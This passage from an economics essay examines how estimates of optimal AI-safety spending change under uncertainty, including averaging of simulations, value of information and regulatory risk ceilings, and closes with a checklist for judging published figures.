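The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP a year. The optimum was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65%, so Jones claims that spending at least 1% is justified in most cases. Only 2% of runs fell between zero and 1%, so almost all the runs that justified any spending justified at least 1%. When he raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10% in a second set of runs, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%, and the share with at least 1% rose to 86.5%.

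These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. Nobody has evidence that ξ is as likely to be 0.9 as 0.1, so the 33% is not the probability that safety spending is useless. The mismatch of units matters even more. Over the same ranges, the condition for zero spending holds in 33% of cases in Jones's units, which matches his result, but in about 85% when the cost in every year counts. With the higher limit on risk, the share of cases with zero spending rises from 13% to about half.

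### One budget under uncertainty

In each simulation, the decision-maker knows every input exactly and picks the best budget for that case. The 8.1% is an average of those budgets. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing which case it is in, and its best choice can be quite different from that average.

In the earlier example, $1 trillion was equally likely to halve the removable risk or to achieve nothing. The best budgets for these two cases average $1.8 trillion, but the best budget chosen without knowing which case is true is about $2.6 trillion.

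Climate economists have run into the same problem. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, explain that the policymaker in a simulation of this kind is always certain, even though the modeller isn't. Such simulations can show which inputs matter, but the average of their results is generally not the best policy under uncertainty. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, compared averaging with finding the best policy under uncertainty, using a standard climate model with uncertain damages. Averaging gave the wrong size for uncertainty's effect on policy, and sometimes the wrong direction. The averaged results could also combine larger emissions cuts with less spending on them.

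Jones's calculation can be redone for a single choice, with the period fixed at ten years. The cost of the last dollar must now equal its average benefit across all the cases. If the inputs are independent, the averages of φ, δ and V multiply to 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, or 0.61. If ξ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, averaging over it gives

1/(1 − s)² = 6.1/(1 + 10s)²

where s is the share of GDP spent each year. Taking square roots gives (1 + 10s)/(1 − s) = 2.47, so s is 11.8%. Stopping the range of ξ at 0.99, as Jones does, raises it to 11.9%.

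The same assumptions therefore produce three budgets. The best budget at the average inputs is 15.8% of GDP, the average of the best budgets is 8.1%, and the best single budget is about 12%. (The 8.1% also averages over different periods, so the comparison isn't exact.)

Counting all ten years of cost lowers the 6.1 to 0.61, and the best single budget is then zero. If the risk ranges up to 10%, the 0.61 rises to 3.05 and the best single budget is 6.4% of GDP a year, even though spending nothing is best in about half of the simulations. The budget's gains where safety spending works well exceed its losses in the other simulations. The share of simulations that favour spending is therefore a poor guide to whether a government should spend.

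### When experts disagree about the probabilities

For a policy with a fixed cost and a small effect on risk, the right summary of the plausible values of Δ is their mean, weighted by how believable each value is. The same holds for δ if the policy would remove a known share of it. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% weight to the superforecasters' ten-year risk of 0.05% and a 10% weight to Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10%. The mean is 1.05%, close to the 1% in the running example. Almost all of it comes from Hubinger's figure, so a government that acts on the mean will be preparing for a danger that it thinks is probably very small.

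Averaging each input separately can give the wrong answer if the inputs are related. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, AI carries a risk of 1.9%, and money can remove a tenth of it. In the second, the risk is 0.1%, and money can remove nine-tenths of it. Multiplying the average risk (1%) by the average removable share (0.5) gives a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, worth $50,000 a person. But the average reduction across the two cases is 0.14 points, worth $14,000 a person. This pattern is plausible for AI, because the systems that are hardest to control may also be the most dangerous.

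An analyst who is unsure of the yearly risk should work out the total risk for each possible value and then average the totals. Averaging the yearly risks first can overstate the total. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2% throughout a century, the total risk is about 43%, while a steady risk of 1% a year would give 63%.

Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, may also make people value safety more. Treich (2010), *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, shows that it raises the VSL if money is worth more to people alive than dead. The effect resembles an increase in the risk of death that people already face. Someone who may well die anyway has less reason to save money and so will pay more for safety.

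Ambiguity aversion usually raises the VSL only slightly. If it makes people treat a 1% risk of death as 2%, and money has no value to them after death, a VSL of $10 million rises to about $10.1 million. Treich concludes that ambiguity aversion can't justify the large premium that environmental regulators seem to put on uncertain risks. An earlier version, *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), finds that ambiguity aversion has an unclear effect on how much effort people make to protect themselves, because it can lower both the cost and the benefit of that effort. *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey, 2018) finds that greater ambiguity doesn't necessarily raise the VSL of someone who dislikes ambiguity.

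Ambiguity aversion can matter much more when people disagree about which model of the danger is right. In a climate calculation by van der Ploeg (2017), the best policy allows peak warming of 3.4 to 7 degrees, depending on the probability that climate sceptics are right. With infinite aversion to ambiguity, the best policy holds peak warming to 3.4 degrees whatever that probability is.

For the analyst who mixes the superforecasters' estimate with Hubinger's, a policy that removes a tenth of the risk is worth about $10,500 a person on average. Under extreme ambiguity aversion, it is worth $100,000 a person, because only the higher estimate, 10%, counts. But under the same rule, the policy is worth nothing if the analyst also doubts that it works at all.

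### Very small probabilities

When a policy changes the risk only slightly, modelling errors can easily be larger than the effect being studied. In the papers on AI and extinction risk, counting ten years of costs as one year's made safety look a tenth as expensive as it was, and assuming a subsistence level of about $1 a year changed one estimate of the acceptable risk by a factor of thousands. Houlden found a coding error that had caused the results to miss some worthwhile pauses.

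Suppose a $100 million project claims to lower extinction risk by 1 in 10 million. American lives are together worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the claimed benefit is $340 million. But suppose only 1 in 100 such projects works as claimed, the rest do nothing, and reviewers approve a tenth of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would approve at most 10 that work and 99 that don't. The average approved project is worth only about $31 million. If some of the 99 made AI slightly more dangerous, the average would be lower.

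The same discount applies to a project that claims a larger effect, but reviewers are more likely to find evidence for or against such a claim. Very high stakes make the problem worse. If an analyst values extinction at 1,000 times the loss to living Americans, a project needs to lower the risk by only 1 in 10 billion to be worth $340 million, and no test could distinguish that reduction from zero.

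### When waiting for evidence is worth its cost

Information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a policy costs $5,000 a person and has a 50% chance of cutting extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points, a benefit worth $20,000 a person, but otherwise has no effect on the risk. Adopting it now gives an expected gain of $5,000 a person. If the government first learned whether the policy worked, it would adopt the policy only if it did, and the expected gain would rise to $7,500. The information is therefore worth up to $2,500 a person, or $850 billion for the country.

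Waiting a year for the information also leaves people unprotected in the meantime. If a tenth of the danger falls in that year, the delay loses $2,000 in the good case, or $1,000 on average, and waiting is still worthwhile. If a third of the danger falls in that year, the average loss is about $3,300, and the government should act at once. Waiting and acting at once are equally good if a quarter of the danger falls in that year. If the policy cost only $500 a person and was certain to cut the risk by at least 0.01 points, worth $1,000, the government should adopt it at once, whatever the research might find.

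It may be more useful to study how effective safety research is than how large the risk is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a limit of about 1% and to delay progress by no more than a year. At full speed, the most advanced system would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months. The regulator can keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

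A regulator that wants a guarantee has to plan for the lowest research productivity it can't rule out. In Gan's scenario, a plan based on such a pessimistic figure costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest plan of the same kind would cost 4.1%, so better evidence could save customers up to about 9% of the value. The scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan doesn't present it as a forecast.

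Waiting to learn how well safety research works matters less when the regulator doesn't need a guarantee. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* tests rules that fix the share of computing power for safety before anyone knows this. It picks the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to the choice of a fully informed regulator. In most of the cases tested, committing early loses little. The exception is when safety research also makes AI more capable, because learning about this side effect changes which rules are feasible.

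Some decisions also hardly depend on the risk estimate. The same paper compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from research on more capable AI. The better choice is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%.

A government can often act now and change course later. Lemoine and Rudik distinguish a plan that fixes every step at the start from a rule that responds to new information. The rule does at least as well as the plan. For a safety budget, that could mean starting with the cheapest measures and deciding in advance which results would raise or lower spending.

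### A checklist for published figures

Gilson reports that nobody can determine the exact optimal level of spending because so much is unknown. A reader can still check whether a published figure is sound enough to use.

1. Identify what the figure measures. A WTP of 5% of GDP is not a recommendation to spend 5%, and an acceptable risk is not a budget.
2. Find the event, the period and the safety measures behind the risk estimate. If the estimate includes disasters that leave most people alive, multiplying all of it by a VSL counts too many deaths.
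3. Look for Δ and the evidence behind it. A high δ with no estimate of what the policy would achieve says little about the policy's value.
4. Add up the cost over every year of the policy, and compare it with the VSL multiplied by the risk that money could remove. If the cost is higher, the figure can't be optimal spending. Jones's 15.8% fails this test.
5. Work out the dollar value of a life that the utility function implies. If it is far from the $10 million to $14 million that US agencies use, the author should explain why.
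6. Check whose lives count and who pays. A programme can be worth its cost to the world but not to the country that funds it.
7. Halve and double the main inputs, first one at a time and then in pairs, and note where the answer reaches zero or reverses. If plausible values lie on both sides of that point, the single figure is not a safe basis for a decision.
8. If the figure comes from simulations, check whether it is the best single choice or an average of choices made with full knowledge.
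9. Look for later corrections, and solve the central equation again with the author's own numbers. For the models discussed here, a spreadsheet is enough.
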